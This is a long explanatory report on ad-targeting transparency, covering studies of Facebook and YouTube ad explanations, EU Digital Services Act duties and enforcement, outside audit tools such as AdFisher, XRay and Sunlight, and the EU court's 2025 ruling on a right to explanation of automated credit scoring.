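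To find out whether this was happening, Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 Facebook users in early 2024 and collected 3,868 ads from them in three rounds about a week apart. Meta does not disclose which ads use Advantage+, so they looked at local ads, such as property listings or ads with a local phone number. Only people in the area could use these services, so an accurate explanation of the targeting should mention either the place or something the person had done. But 67% of the local ads came with only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. A small business might have set its audience too wide, though it would then be paying to reach people who could never become customers.

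The study also tested Facebook's "See less" setting, which lets people mark a topic. Facebook promises that they will then get fewer ads about it and that advertisers will not be able to target them for an interest in it. The researchers chose parenting and body weight control because earlier studies had found that ads on these topics can distress people who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. They randomly selected 74 participants, who marked their topic, while the others did nothing. Some participants were getting no ads on their topic, so the researchers had them visit the websites of companies such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta.

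| Share of ads about the topic | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16% | 14% |
| Parenting, no action | 13% | 19% |
| Body weight control, marked "See less" | 4% | 11% |
| Body weight control, no action | 3% | 16% |

The shares count a loosely related ad as half an ad. For both topics, people who used the control did better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova call the control ineffective. That may be slightly too strong, because with at most 22 ads per person the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the share of weight-loss ads nearly tripled among people who used the control, which would hardly satisfy someone trying to avoid them. Women aged 25 to 45, the group most likely to have young children, benefited less from marking parenting than other participants did.

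Castleman and Korolova's explanation is that the control blocks an attribute that advertisers no longer have to use. A visit to a weight-loss company's website can be enough for a model to select someone, even if they have switched off "interest in weight loss". Most of the notices on these unwanted ads were also generic, so they didn't indicate which other setting to try.

### What Articles 26 and 39 require

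Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to make clear, for each ad, that it is an ad, who is behind it and who paid for it. They must also give "meaningful information", easy to reach directly from the ad, about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient" and, where possible, how to change them. The article also forbids ads based on profiling with especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. A notice that omits targeting criteria makes this ban harder to enforce, because the people affected cannot see when an advertiser has broken it.

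Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant for people who check the system from outside, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a public, searchable repository of the ads they have shown, until a year after each ad last ran. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for the ad, when it ran and how many people it reached. If the ad was meant for particular groups, the entry must also give the main parameters used to select them, including any used to exclude people, which Facebook's notices in 2018 never mentioned.

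Article 26 covers the choices of the platform's own models more clearly than Article 39 does. Article 26 refers to whatever determined who received the ad, which plainly includes a model's choice. Article 39 refers to the groups an ad was intended for, which a platform could read as only the groups the advertiser intended. The Act's preamble states that repositories should cover delivery criteria as well as targeting criteria, but a preamble only guides how the articles are interpreted and creates no duties of its own.

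### 48,511 notices from German users

Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, in *A Year Under the DSA* (2026), tested the platforms against both articles. They used 48,511 notices from people in Germany, collected through Who Targets Me, a browser extension for studying online ads, particularly political ones. When a volunteer sees an ad, the extension opens the notice as if the volunteer had clicked on it and saves the text. Facebook supplied 38,011 of the notices, going back to 2017. Another 3,500 each came from Instagram, YouTube and X, between September 2024 and March 2025.

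They sorted the reasons in the notices by whether the notice gave a specific value (such as "aged 18–24" rather than "your age"), whether it made clear who had chosen the criterion (the advertiser or the platform), and whether it identified the source of the data.

| Reasons given in the notices | Facebook | Instagram | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a specific value | 99% | Over 99% | 77% | 1% |
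| Who chose the criterion | Advertiser and platform shown separately | 56% advertiser, 33% platform | 89% advertiser, none platform | 84% not stated, 11% Google |
| With a source for the data | 84% of those checked | 72% | About 15% | About 15% |

Instagram's explanations were the best overall. YouTube mostly gave phrases like "Your activity" or "Your age". Sometimes it listed several that were nearly identical, such as Google's estimate of a person's interests and its estimate of their areas of interest. None of the notices on X mentioned the role of X's own systems.

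The high scores for Facebook and Instagram need careful interpretation. "Aged 18 or over and living in the United States" counts as specific in this test, because it contains values, but as generic in Castleman and Korolova's. Both classifications are reasonable, because a notice can give the exact value of every criterion the advertiser set and still not explain why the reader was chosen from two hundred million people.

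Until 2019, Facebook's notices closely followed the advertiser's menu of targeting options, such as ages, places and interests. In 2023 Meta split the notice into the advertiser's choices and a section on the user's own activity, with reasons such as having interacted with ads about travel. According to Benzaamia and colleagues, this made it clearer who had decided what, but the notices lost details such as a person's employer or education, and much of the information about where the data came from.

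Nobody outside the platforms can check most notices for accuracy, so the researchers ran a small experiment on YouTube with four new profiles: one not logged in, one with ad personalisation off, one with personalisation on but search history off, and one with both on. Each profile ran the same 60 searches, such as "Rent a car", and 11 ads appeared for all four. On these ads, the notices listed search terms as a reason for the profile with both settings on, but only the time of day and general location for the other three. Most likely, the searches triggered the ads in every case and YouTube disclosed this to only one profile. Eleven ads is a small sample, and Google may have picked the same ad for different reasons, but if the researchers are right, the people who had restricted Google's use of their data also got the least information about that use.

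### What the public repositories leave out

Benzaamia and colleagues then looked up the same ads in the public repositories. Meta's repository gives only the age, gender and location that the advertiser chose. Google's lists five broad labels, such as "Demographic info" and "Topics of interest", without values. X supplies files of unlabelled terms, so "computer games" might be an interest, a topic or a keyword.

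Matching a notice to its repository entry was difficult because the platforms do not use the same identifier for an ad in both places. The researchers could link only 189 ads for Google, about 6% of their YouTube sample, and 1,458 for X. Nearly half of the Facebook ads with a valid identifier had no match in Meta's repository, although they had run less than a year before.

They then counted how often a type of targeting shown in a user's notice was missing from the public entry for the same ad. The overall rates were 46.5% for Google and 28.9% for X. The table breaks these down, using counts calculated from the study's percentages, and adds Meta on the same basis.

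| Kind of targeting in the notice | Missing at Google | Missing at X | Missing at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 of 189 | 0 of 1,427 | 0 of 565 |
| Age, gender and similar | – | 4 of 1,064 | 0 of 580 |
| Time of day | 131 of 131 | – | – |
| Keywords or content | – | 0 of 9 | – |
| Interests and behaviour | 33 of 79 | 175 of 257 | 422 of 422 |
| Advertiser's customer list | 0 of 1 | 409 of 440 | 5 of 5 |
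| Similarity to other people | 41 of 41 | 429 of 432 | 15 of 15 |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | – | 57 of 84 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 205 of 441 (46.5%) | 1,074 of 3,713 (28.9%) | 453 of 1,598 (28.3%) |

The overall figures are a poor basis for comparing X with Google, though they favor X. Most of Google's omissions concern the time of day, which matters little to anyone worried about profiling. X's average is improved by thousands of mentions of age and place, which its repository almost always includes. For the four kinds of targeting based on what a person has done or whom she resembles, X's repository omitted 88% of what the notices contained, Google's 61% and Meta's all of it. A journalist using these repositories could learn that an ad targeted women over 40 in Berlin, but rarely that it targeted people interested in weight loss.

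When an ad had both a notice and a repository entry, the two sometimes gave different targeting information. One user on X saw a notice that an advertiser wanted to reach people interested in data centres, while the repository listed "laptop computers" and "desktop". The researchers could not tell which was right. X's own system might have adjusted the audience, but neither the notice nor the repository showed this.

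Google's repository also attributed targeting choices to advertisers who had not made them. Benzaamia and colleagues ran a YouTube campaign in France and selected only the country, leaving Google's models to find the audience. The public entry listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's selections. This repeats the 2018 problem of the unchosen location in a record meant for regulators. If an automated system steered a job ad away from older people, an investigator reading the repository could wrongly blame the employer. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on X, but X had not approved them as advertisers when the study ended.

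Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that the platforms widely fail to comply with Article 39, and that many of the notices may also fall short of Article 26. The argument on Article 39 is stronger where a repository leaves out the advertiser's own choices, as Meta's does with interests. Where the missing information is about the platforms' own models, the argument depends partly on how much weight a court gives the preamble.

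### Fines, promises and appeals

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million. It was the first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The news agency Agence Europe reported that €35 million of the fine was for advertising transparency. The rest concerned X's paid blue ticks and researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X's ad repository lacked critical information, such as the content and topic of an ad and the legal entity paying for it. These are more basic faults than missing interests. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The advertising part of X's fine was little more than 1% of its annual revenue of almost €3 billion.

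X promised changes and also went to court. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the promises, including better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and access for other software. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* adds that users will be able to filter ads by targeting criteria. The filter will work only for criteria that X puts in the repository. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found the plan insufficient in June 2026, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission still accepted it in July, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

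X challenged the fine at the EU's General Court in February 2026, alleging an "incomplete and superficial investigation", procedural errors and "prosecutorial bias", according to heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In September the United States government announced that it would join the case on X's side, Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported. The Commission replied that American support did not change its position and that it would defend the fine in court, according to El Plural's *Bruselas planta cara a EEUU y defenderá ante la Justicia la multa* (2026).

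The Commission objected to TikTok's ad repository in May 2025 and later accepted binding commitments instead of imposing a fine. According to ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, the main commitments are to publish each ad in full, as it appeared in users' feeds and with its links, add it to the repository within 24 hours, and disclose the targeting criteria.

Other companies have challenged the duty to publish in court. Amazon won a temporary order delaying publication of information about its advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned it, and the companies behind Pornhub and XVideos failed to get similar orders. Peers also notes that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of the largest services in August 2026, so Article 39 now covers any ads they show in the EU.

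The cases against X and TikTok concerned the repositories and did not settle whether a notice that reads "Your activity" gives a user meaningful information under Article 26. A user who thinks it does not can complain to her national regulator, but it is less clear whether she can also sue the platform. Peers writes that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act themselves, although the Amsterdam court heard the Bits of Freedom case against Meta over Article 27.

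## Testing advertising systems from outside: AdFisher and Sunlight

Researchers could check whether Facebook's notices were accurate only when they had bought the ads themselves. Most people who want to know how an ad system uses data see only the ads it shows them. They can still learn a good deal without the company's help by simulating many users, changing one thing about a randomly chosen half, and comparing the ads the two groups see. This method turns counter-profiling, which early critics dismissed as guesswork, into an experiment.

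### Six profiles and a permutation test

A browser with no history and no cookies looks like a new person to an advertising system. A researcher can open many such browsers, give half of them some experience, then send all of them to the same page and record what each one is shown. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), for example, each fresh profile plays a sports video, opens 20 news articles from one political or misinformation category, and then returns to YouTube, where the researchers record its recommendations. Researchers have to assign the experiences at random, because otherwise some other difference, such as the time of day, could explain the result.

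Suppose a researcher creates six profiles and picks three at random to visit websites about payday loans. All six then open the same news site, and she counts the loan ads each one is shown. The three that visited the loan sites get 9, 7 and 6 ads, and the others get 4, 3 and 1.

If the visits had no effect, each profile would have received the same number of ads in either group. There are 20 ways to choose three profiles out of six, and random assignment made each equally likely. Only the one that occurred puts the three highest counts in the "visited" group. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the visits had no effect, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. It is one-sided because it counts only groupings in which the visiting profiles got more ads. This method is called a permutation test.

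By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one just misses the threshold. With four profiles of each kind there are 70 possible groupings, and an equally clean split would give a p-value of 1/70, or about 0.014. With one profile of each kind there are only two groupings, so the p-value cannot be below 0.5. If Marta asked a friend who works days to apply for the same washing machine, and the shop offered the friend instalments, she would have reason to be suspicious but very little evidence.

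### Job ads for simulated men and women

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built AdFisher, a tool that runs automated experiments on a large scale. They used it on Google's ads and on Ad Settings, a page where people could see and change the interests and demographic details Google had inferred about them.

In May 2014, AdFisher set the gender to female on half of 1,000 new profiles and to male on the other half. Every profile visited the 100 most popular employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* site. The computer could run only ten browsers at a time, and the available ads change from hour to hour, so the test compared each profile only with others in its batch of ten.

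AdFisher trained a program on the ads shown to 900 profiles to tell the simulated men from the simulated women, so the researchers did not have to guess in advance which ads would differ. Tested on the remaining 100 profiles, the program was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The last 100 were kept apart because a program that searches thousands of ads will always find some pattern, and only new data can show whether it is a coincidence. AdFisher then shuffled the labels a million times for the permutation test. After correction for the number of experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005.

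The two ads that best identified a male profile came from a career coaching service and promised jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The more common ad reached 402 of the 500 men and 60 of the 500 women.

The result depended heavily on this one advertiser. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the number of ads from the service had fallen from 2,170 to 48. All 48 went to men, but that was too few for the difference between the groups to be significant. Three other versions of the gender experiment also found nothing significant. The May finding is very unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't measure how often Google's ads treated men and women differently.

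### What Google's settings page left out

Another AdFisher experiment tested whether Ad Settings fully accounted for the ads people saw. Half of 1,000 profiles visited 100 websites about substance abuse while the other half did nothing. The profiles that had visited the sites then received 3,309 ads for one drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre, 16% of all the ads they saw. The other group received none. Yet the settings page listed no interests for any of the 500 profiles that had visited the sites. The two groups also differed significantly in three variations of the experiment, including one that collected ads from the *Guardian*.

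Profiles that visited websites about disability received 1,076 ads titled "Mobility Lifter" or "Standing Wheelchairs", and the comparison group again received none. This time the settings page listed interests, but none directly concerned disability.

Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have already visited its website. The rehabilitation centre's site was among the 100. If they are right, Google may never have inferred that anyone had an addiction, and the page may have accurately listed the inferences it was designed to show. The ads could still reveal sensitive information to family members who share a computer. Google's policy at the time also prohibited remarketing based on health information.

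The page did give people some control. Among profiles with an interest in online dating, those that had it removed received 34 ads containing words such as "dating" or "romance", compared with 109 for those that kept it. The same test for weight loss found no significant effect.

### Who was responsible

Random assignment can show that the gender setting changed the ads, but not who caused the change. The coaching service may have asked to reach men, or Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click. Other advertisers may also have paid more to reach women, leaving less room for its ads. Datta and colleagues thought it more likely that Google had lost control of a huge automated system than that it had broken its own policies. They pointed out that Google and the advertiser, unlike outsiders, each had enough information to audit the other.

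Such an experiment also cannot prove that a company does not use a particular piece of data. Google might, for instance, have noticed that all the browsers shared one internet address and stopped personalising their ads. A profile with its gender set to female is also only a substitute for a woman with years of browsing history. The experiments are therefore most useful for giving regulators, who can demand internal records, a good reason to investigate.

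### Hundreds of emails in a few dozen accounts

Until November 2014, Google chose ads in Gmail partly by the content of people's messages. AdFisher tests one difference at a time, so it would be slow to find which of several hundred emails triggered an ad. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool of the same name that tests many emails at once. It creates extra accounts and fills each with a different random selection of the same emails. If an ad appears mostly in accounts that contain one particular email, that email probably triggered it.

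This takes surprisingly few accounts. Suppose each email has a one in two chance of being placed in any account, and an ad appears in ten accounts that all contain an email about debt. The chance that a particular unrelated email is also in all ten is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. With 100 unrelated emails, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is in all ten, which would make it impossible to tell from these accounts whether that email or the one about debt triggered the ad. Doubling the number of unrelated emails to 200 roughly doubles that risk, but one more account showing the ad halves it again. The number of accounts needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails. In practice XRay needs more accounts, because an ad does not appear in every account that contains the email that triggers it, and sometimes appears in accounts that don't.

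Amazon and YouTube tell people why they recommend a product or a video, so the researchers could check XRay's results there. For Gmail, the researchers judged the links by hand. On all three services, 80% to 90% of the links XRay reported were right, and it found a similar share of the real links. In a small trial on Gmail, an ad for shamanic healing by phone appeared in 16 accounts, all of which held an email about depression. An email about divorce attracted ads for wedding ceremonies, apparently because it contained the word "marriage".

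### How Sunlight corrects for thousands of tests

XRay was right most of the time, but it could not estimate how likely any one link was to be a coincidence. In 2015, Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues from the same Columbia University group addressed this with a second tool, Sunlight. It splits the accounts into two sets, using the first to form hypotheses, such as "this ad targets the email about debt", and the second to test them.

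In the Gmail experiment, each email had a 20% chance of being in any account. If an ad appeared in *N* of the test accounts, and *B* of those contained the suspected email, the p-value is the chance of finding the email in at least *B* of them by luck:

p = Σ<sub>i=B..N</sub> C(N, i) × 0.2<sup>i</sup> × 0.8<sup>N−i</sup>

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* accounts out of *N*. If the ad appeared in ten test accounts and all ten held the email, p is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If it appeared in only three and all three did, p is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.008.

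A p-value of 0.008 would be convincing for a single ad, but Sunlight tests many. If 1,000 untargeted ads each appeared in three test accounts, about eight would produce a match this good by luck. Sunlight offers two corrections. The stricter one, Holm–Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest of 1,000 p-values by 1,000, the next smallest by 999 and so on, and stops at the first result that is not below 0.05. The ad seen in three accounts fails, since 0.008 × 1,000 is 8, while the ad seen in ten passes easily. Holm–Bonferroni keeps the chance of reporting any false links to at most 5%. The other correction, Benjamini–Yekutieli, is the default and allows some false links, as long as they make up no more than 5% of the reported links on average.

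Both corrections reduce statistical power more as an experiment grows. The table gives the share of hypotheses with a p-value below 0.05 in two collections of ads from ordinary websites.

| Different ads collected | No correction | Benjamini–Yekutieli | Holm–Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,867 | 88% | 74% | 61% |
| 19,808 | 75% | 46% | 21% |

Sunlight therefore misses many real links. Every link it reported on the Amazon and YouTube data was right, but it found only 46% of the real links on Amazon and 52% on YouTube, while XRay found 78% and 68%. For someone about to accuse an advertiser, missing real links is probably better than reporting false ones. Sunlight also assumes that what one account sees does not affect what another sees, which may not hold if an advertiser's daily budget runs out. AdFisher's permutation test does not need this assumption.

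For 33 days in the autumn of 2014, the researchers collected ads in 119 Gmail accounts containing more than 300 test emails. Google then stopped showing ads in Gmail. Sunlight classed 2,890 of the 19,543 different ads as targeted. Some of these ads targeted emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money trouble, although a Gmail help page said that Google would not target ads on such information. Half of the targeted ads appeared at least 48% of the time beside an email other than the one they targeted, so users often could not have found the reason for an ad by looking at the message on their screen. As with AdFisher, the results do not show whether Google or the advertisers intended this targeting.

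### Test accounts that read what they see

Older test accounts follow a fixed script. In newer audits, a language model reads each post and decides how the invented user would react.

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The DSA's Blind Spot* to test compliance with Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which bars platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. In December 2025 they ran pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany, one posing as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old, with the same gender and interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). For an hour a day over ten days, each account watched and liked videos on its topic and skipped the rest.

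The paid ads that the minors saw on TikTok showed no sign of profiling. But the minors also saw videos, often unlabeled, in which influencers or brands promoted products without paying TikTok. These videos closely matched the minors' interests, and the profiling was five to eight times as strong as in paid ads shown to adults. The Act does not count these videos as advertisements because the platform receives no money for promoting them.

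The 7,095 videos came from only six accounts, so they are weaker evidence than 7,095 independent observations would be. The researchers tested significance by treating each ad as a separate observation, but the ads TikTok shows to one account are not independent of one another. There are only six ways to assign three interests to the three minors' accounts, so a permutation test could not have given a p-value below 1/6. The legal gap exists regardless of the size of the effect.

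Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, worked with far more accounts, though they studied posts on X rather than ads. They wrote 14 personas with set political views and planned 80 accounts for each, or 1,120 in total, changing the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping the persona the same. The experiment ran for 24 days from the American election on 5 November 2024. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed.

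Changing the age, gender or location made almost no difference on average across all personas. Within single personas, statistically significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, so roughly half of them may be false positives. The researchers had to disguise the accounts because X suspends those it identifies as automated. For instance, they added pauses and used internet addresses that matched each account's supposed location.

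### Ads donated by real people

Lécuyer and his XRay colleagues suggested that real users could get around such blocking by pooling the ads they receive, since a company would be unlikely to close its own customers' accounts to stop them. This is data donation, in which people voluntarily give copies of their own data to researchers or a campaign. Volunteers have donated ads and the notices attached to them through the browser extension Who Targets Me, and people in Germany have donated their credit reports.

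Donated data show what happens to people with real histories, which fresh browsers lack. But donors are volunteers, and people who install an extension to study political ads are unlikely to be typical. They also differ in many ways, so if the women in a panel see fewer ads for well-paid jobs than the men, the cause could be their gender, their occupations or the sites they visit. Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons avoided this problem by randomly assigning its volunteers to groups.

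Extensions also stop working when a platform redesigns its pages. Benzaamia and colleagues report gaps for this reason in the Facebook notices that Who Targets Me has collected since 2017, and such gaps can be mistaken for changes in advertising.

Platforms can also act against the researchers. New York University's Ad Observatory project used an extension, Ad Observer, that let thousands of volunteers share the political ads they saw on Facebook and the notices attached to them. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad library. Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith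 research in the public interest.

### Researchers' right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a right that the New York team lacked. The article applies to the same very large platforms and search engines that must keep ad repositories, and it has two parts.

The first part, Article 40(12), has been in force since 2023 and covers public data, such as posts anyone can read. Platforms must give access without undue delay to qualifying researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to minors. The second part covers non-public data. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, must first approve the researchers, who have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The platform can ask for changes to a request,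 for example to protect trade secrets. The Commission adopted the detailed procedure in July 2025, and a portal for requests opened that autumn.

Researchers' access to public data has been patchy. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and platforms that demand to see draft publications before release. The official interfaces also return different data from what ordinary users see, and the platforms largely decide what to include. X has contested a German court decision that would force it to share data with researchers. Researchers' access to public data was also one of the issues behind X's 2025 fine.

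*Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that applicants for non-public data must show that the data they request are necessary and proportionate, but may not know enough about what a platform holds to say precisely what they need. The procedure requires platforms to publish inventories of their data, which should help, but does not specify which categories they must make available. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that researchers often need data to win the grants that would pay for obtaining data, which favours large, established groups.

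Outside methods therefore remain necessary even where the law is strongest. NetLab UFRJ's *Social Media Data Transparency Index*, for which researchers in Rio de Janeiro and Cambridge compared 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil, found somewhat better access in the EU. But X's European ad repository returned no results when the researchers tested it. They recommend that researchers build browser tools and collect donated data wherever official access is poor.

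Article 40 does not cover lenders or data brokers, so a researcher who wanted to know whether Marta's lender gives lower scores to people who shop at night would have no right to its data. Fresh browser profiles would not help much either, because the lender scores people from files that brokers have compiled under real names and addresses, and an invented person has no file.

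## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

Most credit scores cannot be tested from outside, so anyone who wants to know why software turned them down has to ask. In February 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what they can expect to be told under Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

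### What the credit firm told CK

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a contract with her because, according to an automated assessment, her credit was too poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that specialises in such assessments, had provided it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The firm went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let CK understand how the firm had arrived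 at the score, and that the firm had broken Article 15.

The ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since losing. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court did not know what exactly to make the firm hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

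- the personal data the firm had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the firm had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value (a formula might, for instance, treat everyone between 30 and 39 alike)

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check its account.

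The information the firm had sent CK indicated that her credit was very good, yet the actual assessment had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court thought the right of access would be useless if a company could give a false answer and the person had no way of finding out. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

### What a company has to explain

The Court began with the word "meaningful", for which other language versions of the GDPR use words closer to "useful", "relevant" or "important". It decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information should be both relevant and easy to understand. Before the ruling, for *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues had volunteers in five countries ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. They found shortcomings and omissions in the answers, and noted that the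 different translations of "meaningful" could lead to different interpretations.

Under the ruling, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The explanation must be short, clear and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The duty applies even if the company's system is complicated.

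The Court based this on the purpose of the right, since people can hardly contest an automated decision under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", although the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble.

The Court did not address each item on the expert's list. It quoted regulators' guidance that companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm, so CK probably has no general right to the formula. That makes sense for a customer who could not use the formula, since a plain summary is easier to read. But a summary is also much harder to test, so it is less suitable for a consumer group with a statistician.

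The ruling helps CK more with the contradiction between her good score and her refusal. If the phone company relied on an assessment that CK never received, that assessment is her personal data and she can demand it. The firm must also explain why that assessment differs from the result it told her about. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", the firm cannot describe a calculation it did not use.

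But the Court gave CK no way to verify the explanation herself. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for her to tell if it was true. The Court replied that she can check her own data by requesting a copy, which is a separate right under Article 15. It did not extend this right to other material she would need, such as other customers' scores. If she suspects the explanation is false, she has to persuade a regulator or a judge to examine it.

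### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law generally excluded the right of access when an answer would reveal a trade secret of the company or of someone else. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the right of access must be weighed against trade secrets case by case, and a national law cannot decide the result in advance.

A company that thinks an answer would expose a trade secret or another person's data must now give the information to the regulator or court handling the case, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Staff of data protection authorities have a duty of secrecy, so a company cannot easily object that showing them its method would make it public.

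Marta's lender might well call its rule about night-time shoppers a trade secret, but it would have to show the rule to the regulator. The regulator could then let Marta learn that the hour of her purchases had counted against her, without giving her the exact weights.

The procedure is slow, though, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for this long. CK won in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. It only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to apply it.

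The right to this explanation also requires an automated decision as defined in Article 22. A firm like Dun & Bradstreet does not itself refuse the contract, but in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that calculating a score counts as such a decision if the client relies heavily on it.

### True explanations that hide the rule

The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation, for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), partly because a company can give one without disclosing how its system works.

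Suppose a lender grants credit if

2 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 3 × missed payments ≥ 5

An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and has missed one payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, and the lender refuses her. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have succeeded with a monthly income of €4,000, since 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5, or with no missed payment, since 2 × 3 − 0 = 6.

Neither explanation includes the rule. A second lender might grant credit to anyone who earns at least €4,000 or has never missed a payment. It would refuse the same applicant and could give her the same two explanations, but it would decide differently about other people.

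| Monthly income | Missed payments | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | 1 | Refuses (score 3) | Refuses |
| €4,000 | 1 | Grants (score 5) | Grants |
| €3,000 | 0 | Grants (score 6) | Grants |
| €4,000 | 2 | Refuses (score 2) | Grants |
| €1,000 | 0 | Refuses (score 2) | Grants |

The difference matters if she wants to try again. She might get a raise to €4,000 but miss another payment. The second lender would accept her, but the first would turn her down even though she had done what its explanation suggested.

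The statements also do not show whether the lender's data were right. The missed payment might belong to someone else with the same name. The lender could still truthfully say that she needed another €1,000 a month, and she might spend years trying to earn it because of a stranger's debt. The other statement would at least make her suspicious. To find the mistake reliably, she needs a copy of her data as well as the explanation.

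Someone has to choose which of the true statements to give. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Because income and missed payments have different units, they divide each change by the amount that the feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed version, and MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median distance of feature *k* from its own median in the lender's records. Suppose this is 2 for income (in thousands) and 1 for missed payments. Raising the applicant's income by 1 then has size 1/2 and removing the missed payment has size 1/1 = 1, so the method reports the income change because it is smaller. At a lender whose customers have more similar incomes, with a median distance of 0.8, the income change has size 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the method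 reports the missed payment instead, even though her data and the rule are the same. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals, which would help here, but the ruling does not specify how many a company must give.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) found further problems. A change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do. A step that helps her get the loan may hurt her elsewhere in life, for example if she leaves a job she likes for a better-paid one. The lender may have changed its model by the time she applies again. They also worried about the power a company gains by choosing which explanation to give.

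Still, Marta could have learned more from a counterfactual than from most of the tools she might have tried. If the lender had written that it would have offered her instalments had she shopped in the daytime, she would have seen what had gone wrong and could have replied that she works nights. But the lender could just as truthfully have written that she would have qualified with a higher income, and then she would have learned nothing about the night-time rule.

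### Whether a technical explanation can settle a dispute

Anyone who knows a formula as simple as the first lender's can check whether a counterfactual is true. Many lenders' models are harder to explain, so companies often use post-hoc explanation methods, programs that examine a finished model and estimate which of a person's data mattered most to the result.

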